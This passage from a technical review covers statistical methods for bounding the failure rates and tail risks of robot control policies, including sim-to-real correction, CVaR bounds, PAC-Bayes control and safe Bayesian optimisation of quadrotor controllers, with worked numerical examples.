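N-SCORE used 43% fewer hardware trials and 70% fewer simulated trials than the full experiment. Most of its improvement over STEP came from partial credit, since WSR did about as well with the same scores. However, partial credit means comparing average scores rather than success rates. A policy that always completes 80% of a task has a higher average score than one that finishes it half the time and otherwise completes 40%, even though the first policy never succeeds. For safety, the score has to measure harm rather than progress.

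The 2026 paper's main theorem also reverses the conditional probability in its guarantee. As printed, it limits the probability that a new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better, but the proof limits the probability that the test declares a policy better when it is not. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 changes, of which 90 bring no improvement, and its test detects 80% of the real improvements. With the false-positive probability limited to 5%, the laboratory can expect up to 4.5 false discoveries and 8 true ones, so more than a third of its announced improvements could be false.

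### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator that is too optimistic stays too optimistic however many trials it runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* corrects for this by running some trials both in reality and in a matching simulation. Let Y be the real score of such a trial and f its simulated score. The estimate of the policy's real performance is

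(average f in many further simulations) + (average of Y − f in the paired trials)

Suppose a policy scores 0.70 on average in 60 real trials, 0.80 in simulations of the same 60 scenes and 0.82 in 2,000 further simulated scenes. The simulator overstates the average score by 0.10 on the paired scenes, so the estimate of the real average is 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72. The simulator's bias doesn't distort this estimate as long as the paired trials measure the bias accurately.

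With enough simulations, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the average of Y − f. Simulation therefore helps only if

Var(Y − f) < Var(Y)

If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. A simulator that gets the average right but cannot predict which scenes are difficult only adds noise. The paper's experiments with 60 paired trials follow this pattern:

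| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

In the first experiment, 700 further simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Adding more simulations soon stops helping, because the 60 paired trials limit how narrow the interval can get. The guarantee also assumes that the paired and the simulated scenes come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the real scenes used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated objects came from a separate library. If the library's objects are easier to grasp, the correction does not remove that difference.

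The method is of little use for proving that failures are rare. Suppose the robot succeeds in all 60 paired trials, both in reality and in simulation. By the zero-failure rule, scenes in which only the real robot fails could still make up as much as 4.9% of all scenes. Running more simulations would not lower that figure.

### Rare-event simulation

Estimating a small probability takes many runs, even in a perfect simulator. Ordinary sampling needs about 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a probability of 0.001 and an error of 1%, which requires ten million runs. Importance sampling, which CeSoR used to make dangerous conditions more common in training, reduces the number of runs needed.

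*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) used importance sampling to test a complete driving system, including its neural networks for perception and control. On a simulated highway, an adaptive version of the method estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling. The estimate depends on the model of normal traffic, so it may be precise but wrong if, for example, real drivers brake hard twice as often as modelled ones. The altered sampling must also be able to produce every kind of accident that the original model could, or the estimate will leave some out.

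### Conditions that laboratories often break

Trials are not independent if one affects the next. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulation benchmark of industrial tasks, a robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state left by earlier jobs. Suppose the robot completes ten runs of ten jobs each without a failure. If all 100 jobs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.0%. But if the jobs in a run always succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent trials, and the bound is 25.9%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends treating the run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs, and the same applies to sequential tests.

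The conclusions a test supports also depend on how its starting conditions were chosen. In the towel-folding experiment, Snyder and colleagues chose five starting positions and repeated each ten times. The 50 trials provide good evidence about those five positions but much less about any other position. For the carrot task, they drew the positions and distracting objects at random, which supports a claim about the whole distribution they sampled. Conditions can also drift during a test, for example when the light fades at sunset. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first rollout.

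Automation makes large tests practical but can introduce scoring errors. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, which resets and scores its own trials. It runs about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing trials a day on one robot, so 2,995 trials would take about three and a half days. But AutoEval starts using its success classifiers once their accuracy exceeds 95%. An error rate near 5% would obscure a failure rate of 0.1%, so people would still have to check the recordings for missed failures.

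Finally, the policy must stay the same throughout the trials. Developers naturally fix a robot after each failure and restart the count. Suppose the fixes achieve nothing and the robot keeps failing 10% of the time. It will still eventually produce 29 clean trials in a row, after about 200 trials on average, and the developers will then claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. They can avoid this error by freezing the final version and testing it once, with a number of trials fixed in advance. Choosing the best of several policies with the same trials used to compute the bound creates a similar problem, so a valid bound has to account for the choice.

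## Bounding the cost of the worst cases from samples

A bound on the failure rate does not show how bad the failures are. CVaR measures their severity, but it takes far more data to certify than a mean. Suppose a rollout can cost at most 100, and 100 independent rollouts all cost nothing. By the zero-failure rule, up to 3.0% of rollouts could still have a nonzero cost. If those rollouts all cost 100, the mean is 3.0, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 59, because they make up more than half of the worst 5% of rollouts. A rare, unseen outcome counts 1/α times as much in the CVaR as in the mean.

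### VaR and the largest cost

VaR is much easier to bound. A rollout's cost is below the VaR with probability at most 1 − α. As in the zero-failure rule, the probability that all N independent costs are below it is at most (1 − α)ᴺ. The largest of the N costs is therefore an upper bound on the VaR with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) builds its verification method for robots on this result. A bound with 95% confidence requires 29 rollouts for α = 0.1, 59 for α = 0.05 and 299 for α = 0.01, whatever the distribution of costs.

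The largest cost keeps rising as N grows, so the bound gets looser with more data. Using a lower-ranked cost avoids this. With 1,000 rollouts and α = 0.05, the 39th largest cost can serve as the bound. It falls below the VaR only if at most 38 of the 1,000 costs reach the VaR, which has a probability of about 4%.

CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at all tail levels from 0 to α. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this formula, which an earlier paper had printed with the tail reversed. Bounding the VaR at every level from 0 to α would bound the CVaR, but 59 rollouts bound the VaR only at levels of about 0.05 and above. The rollouts set no upper limit at lower levels, which make up almost the whole average when α = 0.05. An engineer has to supply that limit, usually the largest cost b that a rollout can have.

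### Moving probability to the maximum

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far a sample can misrepresent a distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of n sampled costs at or below any given value is at most

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

higher than the true probability, and this holds for all values at once. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, turned it into a bound on CVaR, which an engineer can calculate in three steps:

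1. Compute ε from the number of rollouts and the error probability.
2. Take a total probability of ε away from the lowest sampled costs and move it to b.
3. Average the worst fraction α of the resulting distribution.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, write the result as a weighted average:

CVaR ≤ (ε/α) · b + (1 − ε/α) · (sample CVaR at the smaller tail level α − ε)

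If ε is at least α, the bound places the whole tail at the maximum cost b, so it is uninformative. At α = δ = 0.05, this happens with fewer than about 600 rollouts. With 1,000 rollouts, the bound still places 77% of the tail at b, even if no rollout had a cost near b. The share falls to 24% with 10,000 rollouts and 8% with 100,000.

The DKW inequality is loose here because its margin ε has to hold across the whole distribution, including the middle, where sample shares vary most. With 10,000 rollouts, the share of costs above the VaR at α = 0.05 has a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points, but ε is 1.22 points. Bounds on the VaR are loose for the same reason when they rely on this inequality. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) uses it to bracket the VaR between two sampled costs. At α = 0.05 and 95% confidence,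 the bracket needs about 2,950 rollouts to have an upper end, partly because it is two-sided, while the largest-cost rule needs 59.

### Bounds that depend on αn

Only about αn of n rollouts fall in the tail, so one might expect the error of a CVaR estimate to shrink with the square root of αn. The margin in the DKW bound shrinks with the square root of α²n instead, which is much worse when α is small. A bound that David Brown published in 2007 has the better dependence. As Pariente and Indelman restate it, the true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by more than

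(b − a) · √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) )

with probability at most δ, where a is the lowest possible cost. The constant 5 makes this bound worse than the DKW bound at α = 0.1, but the order soon reverses. The table gives the number of rollouts at which each bound can first fall below b, at 95% confidence:

| α | DKW bound | Brown's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 205 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 410 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 2,050 |
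| 0.001 | 1.5 million | 20,500 |

Brown's proof assumes continuous costs, so it does not cover collision counts or scores with a few fixed values. The DKW bound covers both.

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, improved on Brown's bound for robots with a low tail cost. For costs between 0 and 1, the main term of their margin is

√( 12 · CVaR · ln(1/δ) / (5αn) )

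with a total error probability of 2δ. The CVaR takes the place of the full range of costs, so the margin is small when the tail cost is small. The unknown CVaR appears on both sides of the inequality, but an engineer can solve for it. The paper's main theorem extends the idea to policies that an algorithm chose using the same data.

The best bound depends on the data. For costs between 0 and 1, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the upper bounds on the CVaR are:

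| Bound | Sample CVaR 0.1, 1,000 rollouts | Sample CVaR 0.1, 10,000 rollouts | Sample CVaR 0.5, 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKW | 0.80–0.87 | 0.32–0.34 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Brown | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The DKW bound has a range because it also depends on how the costs vary within the tail. It can be the lowest of the three when the tail costs are high and similar. Thomas and Learned-Miller likewise found that their upper bound was tighter than Brown's in most of their tests but could be looser. With 1,000 rollouts and a sample CVaR of 0.1, even the best of these bounds is five times the sample value.

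### Costs without a known maximum

If costs have no upper limit, no number of rollouts can bound the CVaR without a further assumption. An event that happens once in a million runs would almost certainly be missing from 1,000 rollouts, yet a high enough cost for that event can make the CVaR arbitrarily large. Kolla and colleagues point out that VaR does not have this problem.

Instead of a maximum cost, a bound can assume a limit on how heavy the tail is. A sub-Gaussian cost has a tail no heavier than that of a Gaussian with a known σ. With 10,000 rollouts of a Gaussian cost and α = 0.05, a typical upper bound on CVaR from Mhammedi and colleagues is about 2.8σ above the mean at 95% confidence, while the true CVaR is 2.06σ above it. Their margin for sub-Gaussian costs again depends on α²n, though they conjecture that αn is possible. They also cover sub-exponential costs, whose tails may be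 heavier.

For still heavier tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes a limit on a moment of the cost, such as its mean square, and truncates extreme samples. This limit works because it restricts how large a cost of a given probability can be. For example, if a delivery robot's mean squared delay is at most 400 square minutes, a delay that occurs once in 10,000 deliveries cannot exceed 2,000 minutes.

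The rollouts cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because the assumptions concern costs that nobody has observed. The direction of a published bound also needs checking, since a safety claim has to limit the chance that the estimated CVaR is too low, whereas Kolla and colleagues limit the chance that it is too high.

Engineers can avoid assumptions about the tail of the cost distribution by capping the cost. If the cost is delivery time, for example, they can end every delivery after 60 minutes. The bound then applies to the capped cost. If the cost is collision force, all impacts above the cap count the same, so the cap has to be above the range of forces where differences in severity matter.

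### From a task to a robustness score

Many robot tasks are defined by a list of requirements instead of a cost. A robustness score turns the list into a number that is positive if a run met the requirements and negative if it did not. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the smallest safety margin along the run, so a small racing car whose closest approach to a wall is 1 m scores 1. For tasks with deadlines or several stages, it uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay clear of the walls and reach the goal within 30 seconds". Unlike a count of failures, the score distinguishes a comfortable success from a near miss.

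Akella and colleagues take the negative of the score as the cost and bound its CVaR. An engineer draws starting conditions at random, runs N rollouts and records the largest cost. By the VaR result, a new rollout costs more than this with probability at most q = 1 − δ^(1/N), the same limit as in the zero-failure rule. The worst case is then that a fraction q of all rollouts have the maximum cost b and the rest have the largest observed cost. Their optimisation problem for the CVaR bound simplifies to exactly this case when q is below α:

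CVaR ≤ (q/α) · b + (1 − q/α) · (largest observed cost)

The value of q needs to be below α, rather than below δ as they suggest. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, q = 0.04 follows their suggestion but gives a bound equal to the maximum.

Their example has three simulated wheeled robots in a 2 m by 1.2 m arena. The robots must stay at least 15 cm apart and get within 10 cm of their goals in 30 seconds. A controller drives each robot to its goal, and a barrier-function filter corrects its commands to prevent collisions. In a successful run, the score is the smallest distance between any two robots minus 0.15 m. The score cannot fall below −0.1, so the maximum cost is 0.1. As printed, the formula for reaching the goals takes the best of the three robots, so one arrival would be enough, but the text says all three must arrive.

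Akella and colleagues chose α = 0.1, q = 0.02 and 95% confidence, which requires 149 rollouts. They repeated the procedure 50 times and compared the bounds with a CVaR estimated from 20,000 rollouts. All 50 CVaR bounds were at or above this estimate, as were all 50 bounds on the entropic VaR, which appeared looser. If each CVaR bound had exactly a 5% chance of being too low, all 50 would hold only about 8% of the time, so the method is probably more cautious than its nominal confidence suggests. This is expected because it treats every rollout outside the fraction q as being as bad as the worst one observed.

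This caution can prevent a robot from passing even if it never fails. With q = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the bound assigns the maximum cost of 0.1 to a fifth of the tail. If the worst of the 149 runs had 2 cm to spare, the bound would be 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.004. Because this is positive, the engineer could not claim that the robots meet their requirements on average in the worst tenth of runs. With 299 rollouts, q falls to 0.01 and the same worst run gives a bound of −0.008, which is low enough to make the claim. But if a single run scores −0.1, the bound equals the maximum cost, whatever the other runs score.

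The delivery robot from earlier, with a true CVaR of 25 minutes at α = 0.2, shows when to use which method. Suppose its recorded delays occur in exactly their true proportions. The 95% upper bounds, in minutes, are then:

| Rollouts | DKW, maximum 60 | Largest cost, maximum 60 | DKW, maximum 600 | Largest cost, maximum 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 43 | 383 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 40 | 139 | 48 |
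| 10,000 | 28 | 40 | 61 | 41 |

The largest-cost bound is better when there are few rollouts or the maximum possible cost is very high, because it moves less probability to that maximum. But it never falls below the largest observed delay, 40 minutes, whereas the DKW bound approaches 25 minutes as the number of rollouts grows. An engineer should choose between them before the test. Computing both and reporting the lower one is valid only if each uses half of δ.

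The counting rule also helps in choosing a controller. The best of 299 randomly drawn controller settings is among the top 1% of all settings with 95% confidence, on whatever score the engineer uses to rank them. A risk bound for the winner must account for its selection from 299 candidates. If the engineer divides δ among the candidates, each needs 431 rollouts instead of 149. Retesting only the winner, with 149 new rollouts, requires far fewer rollouts in total.

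### Samples from a different distribution

Thousands of rollouts are affordable in simulation but rarely on a real robot. Pariente and Indelman proved a bound for this situation. Let X be the cost that matters and Y a related cost that is easier to sample. Suppose that, for every value z, the probability that Y is at most z exceeds the probability that X is at most z by no more than a discrepancy d. Then, if d is below α and b is the largest possible value of either cost,

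CVaR_α(X) ≤ (d/α) · b + (1 − d/α) · CVaR_{α−d}(Y)

This is the DKW bound with d in place of ε. The earlier bound is the special case where Y is the recorded sample of X and the DKW inequality gives the discrepancy. If the engineer knows Y only from n samples, the two errors add, and d + ε replaces d.

For a robot, X could be the real cost and Y the simulated one. The condition is one-sided, so a simulator that always overestimates the cost has a discrepancy of zero, however inaccurate it is. But if an optimistic simulator has d = 0.02, the bound at α = 0.1 assigns the maximum cost to a fifth of the tail, even after infinitely many simulations. At α = 0.02 or below, the same simulator gives no useful bound.

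The theorem takes d as given, but finding it is the hard part. In their experiment, Pariente and Indelman replaced a mixture of several Gaussians with a single Gaussian, both cut off at −1 and 1. Computing the bounds from the single Gaussian was about three times as fast as estimating the CVaR from the mixture. They estimated d by sampling both distributions and taking the largest difference between them. This gives an estimate, not an upper bound, and it requires samples from the mixture, which the method is supposed to avoid. The approach makes sense for a planner that estimates d once in advance and then uses the simpler distribution thousands of times.

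Measuring d with real rollouts does not help to certify a single policy. A valid limit on d from m real rollouts must include the DKW error for m samples plus any observed difference between simulation and reality. Applying the DKW bound directly to the same m rollouts leaves out the observed difference, so the result is at least as tight. Either way, the engineer needs about 600 real rollouts at α = δ = 0.05. The paired method for correcting a simulated mean avoids this problem because it uses the correlation between real and simulated scores in the same scenes, while this bound compares only the two overall distributions.

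Knowledge of the simulator could also provide a limit on d. Suppose that at each step, given the same history, the probability of any event in the simulator is within 0.1 percentage points of its real probability. Over 50 steps the differences can add up to 5 points, which makes the bound useless at α = 0.05. Few engineers could justify even a limit of 0.1 points per step for contact with loose ground.

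Cleaveland and colleagues instead measure the difference between simulated and real paths. If the two paths never differ by more than 10 cm under the same disturbances, the distance to a wall also differs by at most 10 cm. By monotonicity and translation invariance, the CVaR of the negative distance is then at most 10 cm higher in reality, and this bound doesn't require a maximum cost. They derive such limits for systems that respond smoothly to disturbances. For more general systems, including their racing car and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, they estimate the difference from simulated and real trajectories. Such a limit suits small errors in friction or steering, but it fails if the real car occasionally skids while the simulated one does not, because a single skid can separate the paths by metres.

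Reusing a discrepancy measured between simulation and reality in earlier trials of another policy saves real rollouts, but it assumes that the simulator is no more optimistic about the new policy than about the old one. Training in the simulator makes this assumption less likely to hold, because it favours policies that do well there, including those that benefit from the simulator's errors.

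## Guarantees built into the learning process

Testing a finished policy on fresh rollouts can bound its risk, but the test uses data that could have improved the policy and does not limit failures during training. PAC-Bayes control computes a bound from the same data that trained the policy. Safe exploration with Gaussian processes limits the risk of each experiment while the robot is learning.

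### The price of choosing a policy

Suppose a designer tries 50 policies in the same 1,000 simulated environments and keeps the best. For a policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's bound adds 0.048 to the average cost at δ = 0.01. To get a bound that holds for the selected policy, the designer can divide δ equally among the 50 policies, which raises the margin to 0.065. The designer can instead give larger shares of δ to policies that seem likely to do well, provided the shares are chosen before seeing any data.

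This does not work for a neural network, because its weights can take infinitely many values and there would be nothing left for each one. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoids the problem by using probability distributions over policies. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robots as follows:

1. Before seeing any training environment, fix a prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies.
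2. Draw N training environments independently and simulate policies in them, scoring each run with a cost between 0 and 1.
3. Use the results to choose a learned distribution P.
4. In a new environment, draw a policy from P and run it.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments,

average cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

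KL is the relative entropy of P with respect to P₀, which measures how far training has moved P from the prior. If P₀ weights 50 policies equally and P puts all its weight on one, KL is ln 50, or about 3.9. If P spreads its weight evenly over ten of them, KL is about 1.6. With N = 1,000, KL = 10 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.097. It falls to 0.066 if KL is zero and rises to 0.23 if KL is 100.

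The bound holds for every P at once, so the algorithm can search for the P that minimizes the right-hand side. This P may have a higher training cost than another that is further from the prior. A poor prior makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds.

Majumdar and colleagues train with this formula but report a tighter bound, which accounts for the fact that failures vary less when they are rare. For a training cost of 0.08 and the same N, KL and δ, the tighter bound is 0.143, while the training formula gives 0.177.

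### Obstacles, grasps and a drone

In the main experiment, a simulated wheeled robot drives at 2.5 m/s for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders. It measures distances along 20 rays and turns away from nearby obstacles. One version chooses among 50 ways of weighting the rays, and another learns ten weights freely. In another task, a simulated arm has to lift objects it has never seen. Its policy passes depth images through a network already trained on photographs, and training changes only the last three layers.

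All the bounds below have 99% confidence:

| Task | Training environments | Bound on failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Obstacles, 50 policies | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Obstacles, ten free weights | 100 | 22.4% | 7.5% |
| Grasping | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Drone among obstacles | 1,000 | 11.4% | 10% (2 of 20 flights) |

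With 100 environments, the policies with free weights collided less often than the best mixture of 50 but had a looser bound, so a designer who compared only the bounds would choose the mixture.

Part of the gap in grasping comes from computation. Averaging the training cost over all possible networks is infeasible, so Majumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 from the learned distribution and added a margin for the sampling error. If the sampled networks failed on 18% of the training objects, this margin alone would add about five percentage points. Sampling more networks would shrink the margin without requiring new objects. Training without the KL term produced a network that succeeded on 78% of new objects, compared with 82% for the PAC-Bayes version, so the term did not harm performance in this task.

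When data are plentiful, testing on separate data gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes. The grasping policy failed on 180 of 1,000 new objects. If those objects were drawn independently, the Clopper-Pearson bound at 99% confidence is about 21%, well below the PAC-Bayes bound of 29.4%. But PAC-Bayes can give a lower bound when there are few environments. If a designer with 100 obstacle courses set aside 50 for testing and the robot failed on four of them, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be 21.5%. The PAC-Bayes bound is 17.8%, and it leaves all 100 courses available for training.

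In the drone experiment, a 75-gram Parrot Swing flew at 2 m/s through real obstacle courses inside a net. It had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The policies were trained only in simulation, and the 11.4% bound applies to simulated courses. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is consistent with the bound, but a drone that failed 25% of the time would do at least as well about 9% of the time. On their own, the flights show only that the failure rate is at most about 36%, at 99% confidence.

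### An average over policies and environments

The bound limits the average failure rate of policies drawn from P. A robot that draws one policy and keeps it may get one that is worse than average. With an average failure rate of 12.1%, almost a quarter of the policies could still fail at least half the time. Drawing a new policy for every environment avoids this risk, but Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical uses may call for a single fixed policy, which they leave to future work.

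The new environments must also come from the same distribution as the training ones. Majumdar and colleagues relax this condition by assuming a limit on the new distribution's relative entropy with respect to the old one. They trained the robot among mostly small cylinders and tested it among cylinders whose average radius was 11 cm larger. With 5,000 training environments, the bound was 19.7% and the measured failure rate was 8.2%. Training directly on the larger cylinders would have given a bound of 11.0%.

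More data cannot close this gap. With their limit of 0.0819 on the relative entropy between the new and training distributions, and a true failure rate of 5.5% in the training distribution, the bound would stay near 17% even with infinitely many training environments. They could calculate the limit because they had designed both distributions. For a robot moving from one city to another, an engineer would have to guess it. The limit also excludes any new distribution containing environments that never occur in the training distribution, because the relative entropy would then be infinite.

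### Bounding the CVaR of a learned policy

Mhammedi and colleagues extended PAC-Bayes bounds to CVaR by rewriting CVaR as a mean. For a continuous distribution, this mean weights each cost in the tail by 1/α and every other cost by zero, as in the dual form of CVaR. Bounds for means then apply, with extra terms because the cost at which the tail begins is unknown.

The paper's main theorem has a flaw as printed. It bounds the average CVaR of the learned policies using the sample CVaR of their averaged costs. Suppose one policy always passes obstacles on the left and another always passes them on the right. The first collides in half of all environments and the second in the other half. With equal weights and a cost of 1 per collision, the averaged cost is 0.5 in every environment, so its CVaR is 0.5. Yet each policy has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.5. With enough data, the printed bound would approach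 0.5, below the true average CVaR of 1. Averaging the policies' own sample CVaRs instead, as a simpler bound mentioned in the paper for comparison does, removes this contradiction. The problem also disappears if nearly all the weight is on one policy.

Even in that case, the tail takes far more data than the mean, as it does for a fixed policy. With KL = 10, α = 0.05 and 99% confidence, the formulas add these margins, for costs between 0 and 1:

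| Training environments | Added to the mean | Added to a sample CVaR of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.097 | More than 1 (no information) |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.07 |

A designer with a few thousand environments is therefore better off using them to train a policy with a low CVaR and bounding only its mean cost or failure rate.

### Large networks

The usual objection to PAC-Bayes bounds is that KL becomes very large for large networks. If the prior and the learned distribution are Gaussians with the same spread, moving one weight's mean by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to KL. Moving a million weights this far gives a KL of 500,000, and reducing the margin to 0.1 would then take 25 million environments. If each weight moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation, 250,000 environments are enough for the same margin.

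The remedy is to start with a prior closer to a good policy. In the grasping task, the layers trained on photographs added nothing to KL because they stayed fixed. Majumdar and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a physical model, an existing method or imitation of a human expert. A designer could also train the prior on some of the environments and compute the bound from the rest. This is valid because the prior does not depend on the data used to compute the bound, but it gives up part of the advantage over a separate test.

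### Safe experiments with a Gaussian process

Bad policies can crash during PAC-Bayes training, which is harmless in a simulator. A robot that learns on real hardware has to avoid dangerous experiments from the start. One approach is to model how safety depends on the controller's settings. Let g(a) be the safety score of setting a, which counts as safe if g(a) ≥ 0. The robot can measure g(a) only by running the controller with that setting, and the measurement is noisy.

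A Gaussian process predicts g(a) for every untested setting. It starts with a prior mean, a prior standard deviation, and a kernel, which specifies how strongly the scores of two settings are correlated. Nearby settings have highly correlated scores. After each experiment, the model computes a new mean μ(a) and a new standard deviation σ(a), which is small near tested settings and large far from them.

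The robot tries a setting only if μ(a) − βσ(a) is at least zero, where a larger β makes the robot more cautious. If β = 2 and the predicted score is 1.2 above the limit, the robot tries a setting with σ = 0.5, because the lower bound is 0.2, but not one with σ = 0.7, because the lower bound is −0.2.

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior standard deviation is 1, and one almost noise-free test gives a score of 1.5. The model then makes these predictions for other settings:

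| Correlation with the tested setting | μ | σ | μ − 2σ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.48 | May try |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 | Just allowed |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.71 | −0.38 | Reject |

A good result at the edge of this region means that more distant settings can be tested, so the safe region grows step by step. SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, chooses among settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, and tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain. It needs at least one safe setting to start, and it may miss a better setting that can only be reached through unsafe ones.

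The formal guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(a) − μ(a)| ≤ βσ(a)

for all settings and throughout all the experiments. If this holds, the robot never tries an unsafe setting. The whole session shares one δ, so the guarantee does not weaken as the robot runs more experiments.

However, g(a) is the score without noise. If the noise comes from real differences between runs, such as gusts of wind, a setting with g(a) just above zero could still break the limit in about half of the runs. An engineer can account for this by requiring a higher score.

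### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt to tune two controller gains on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller had to move the drone one metre within five seconds. The 10,000 possible combinations of gains included some that were certain to cause a crash. The drone started with a stable but sluggish controller, and "safe" meant not performing much worse than that. As printed, their formula for the score would make the starting controller unsafe, but the intended limit is clear from the text.

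With β = 2, the algorithm ran 30 experiments, and none fell below the limit. It first tested settings close to the initial ones, then moved outward to enlarge the safe region, and finally refined the best settings. The resulting controller was fast and smooth. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which ignores safety, would have begun with an unstable controller because the model was most uncertain there.

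The 30 results all come from one session in which each choice depended on earlier results. They are therefore not independent trials of the method, and they provide little evidence of how often such a session would go wrong.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the algorithm to several safety limits, and one experiment showed why this was necessary. When they defined safety only by how closely the drone followed its target, the algorithm moved towards very aggressive controllers, which amplified sensor noise. They stopped after a serious crash. They then limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 rad/s, and the algorithm stayed within that limit. The crash happened because the original safety score did not measure the danger, not by chance within the allowed failure probability δ.

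They also tuned the drone to fly a circle with a radius of one metre, where its average error had to stay within 20 cm. They treated speed as an additional input to the model, so they could use what the drone had learned at 1 m/s to choose settings for higher speeds. The highest speed that kept the error within the limit was 1.8 m/s. Choosing each new setting took less than a second on a laptop.

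### What β would have to be

The theorem does not allow an engineer to choose β freely. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the formula

β = B + 4s√( γ + 1 + ln(1/δ) )

Here, s describes the size of the measurement noise, γ is the most information that the measurements so far could provide about g, and B is an upper limit on the norm of g in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm is large if g takes extreme values or changes more abruptly than the kernel suggests.

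Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the resulting β too conservative to be practical in experiments and used β = 2 instead. They note that a constant β roughly limits the risk of each experiment rather than of the whole session. Even if the Gaussian process describes g perfectly, a setting whose lower bound is exactly zero has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe at β = 2. Over 30 such independent experiments, the chance of at least one unsafe setting is about 50%. Most of the drone's experiments were probably well inside the safe region, so its actual risk would have been lower. If the model is right, raising β to 2.94 would limit the chance of any unsafe setting in 30 experiments to 5%.

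The model is the larger concern. A function with norm B cannot exceed B prior standard deviations in size. For the first drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the prior standard deviation to 5% of the starting controller's cost. A setting that costs twice as much as that controller therefore scores about 20 standard deviations below zero, so B, and therefore β, would have to be about 20. Their search range included settings that certainly crash, where the cost could be even higher. Assuming instead that g is a random draw from the prior does not help, because such a draw would almost never fall 20 standard deviations from the mean.

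The drone's clean record is therefore evidence that the method can work with β = 2, but the theorem does not explain it. A wider prior and a range that excludes known crash settings would make the assumptions more realistic but would require more experiments.

### A constant that nobody knows

Following the formula also requires a value for B. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that there is no practical way to derive one from what people know about a real system. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too high a value makes the robot overcautious, while too low a value may lead to unsafe experiments.

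*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes replacing B with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the safety score can change. If the score can change by at most 10 per unit of gain, and a test shows a score of at least 1.4 at one setting, every setting within 0.14 units of it is safe. This limit is easier for an engineer to understand than B. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm.

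That paper and *PACSBO* instead estimate the norm from the robot's own measurements, aiming to overestimate it. *PACSBO* needs no norm in advance. The 2025 paper also proves that its complete algorithm is safe with high probability; according to the paper, earlier work had guaranteed only the norm estimate. Such estimates still need assumptions about untested settings, because safety could drop in a narrow range between two measurements, however many are taken.

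### More parameters and whole motions

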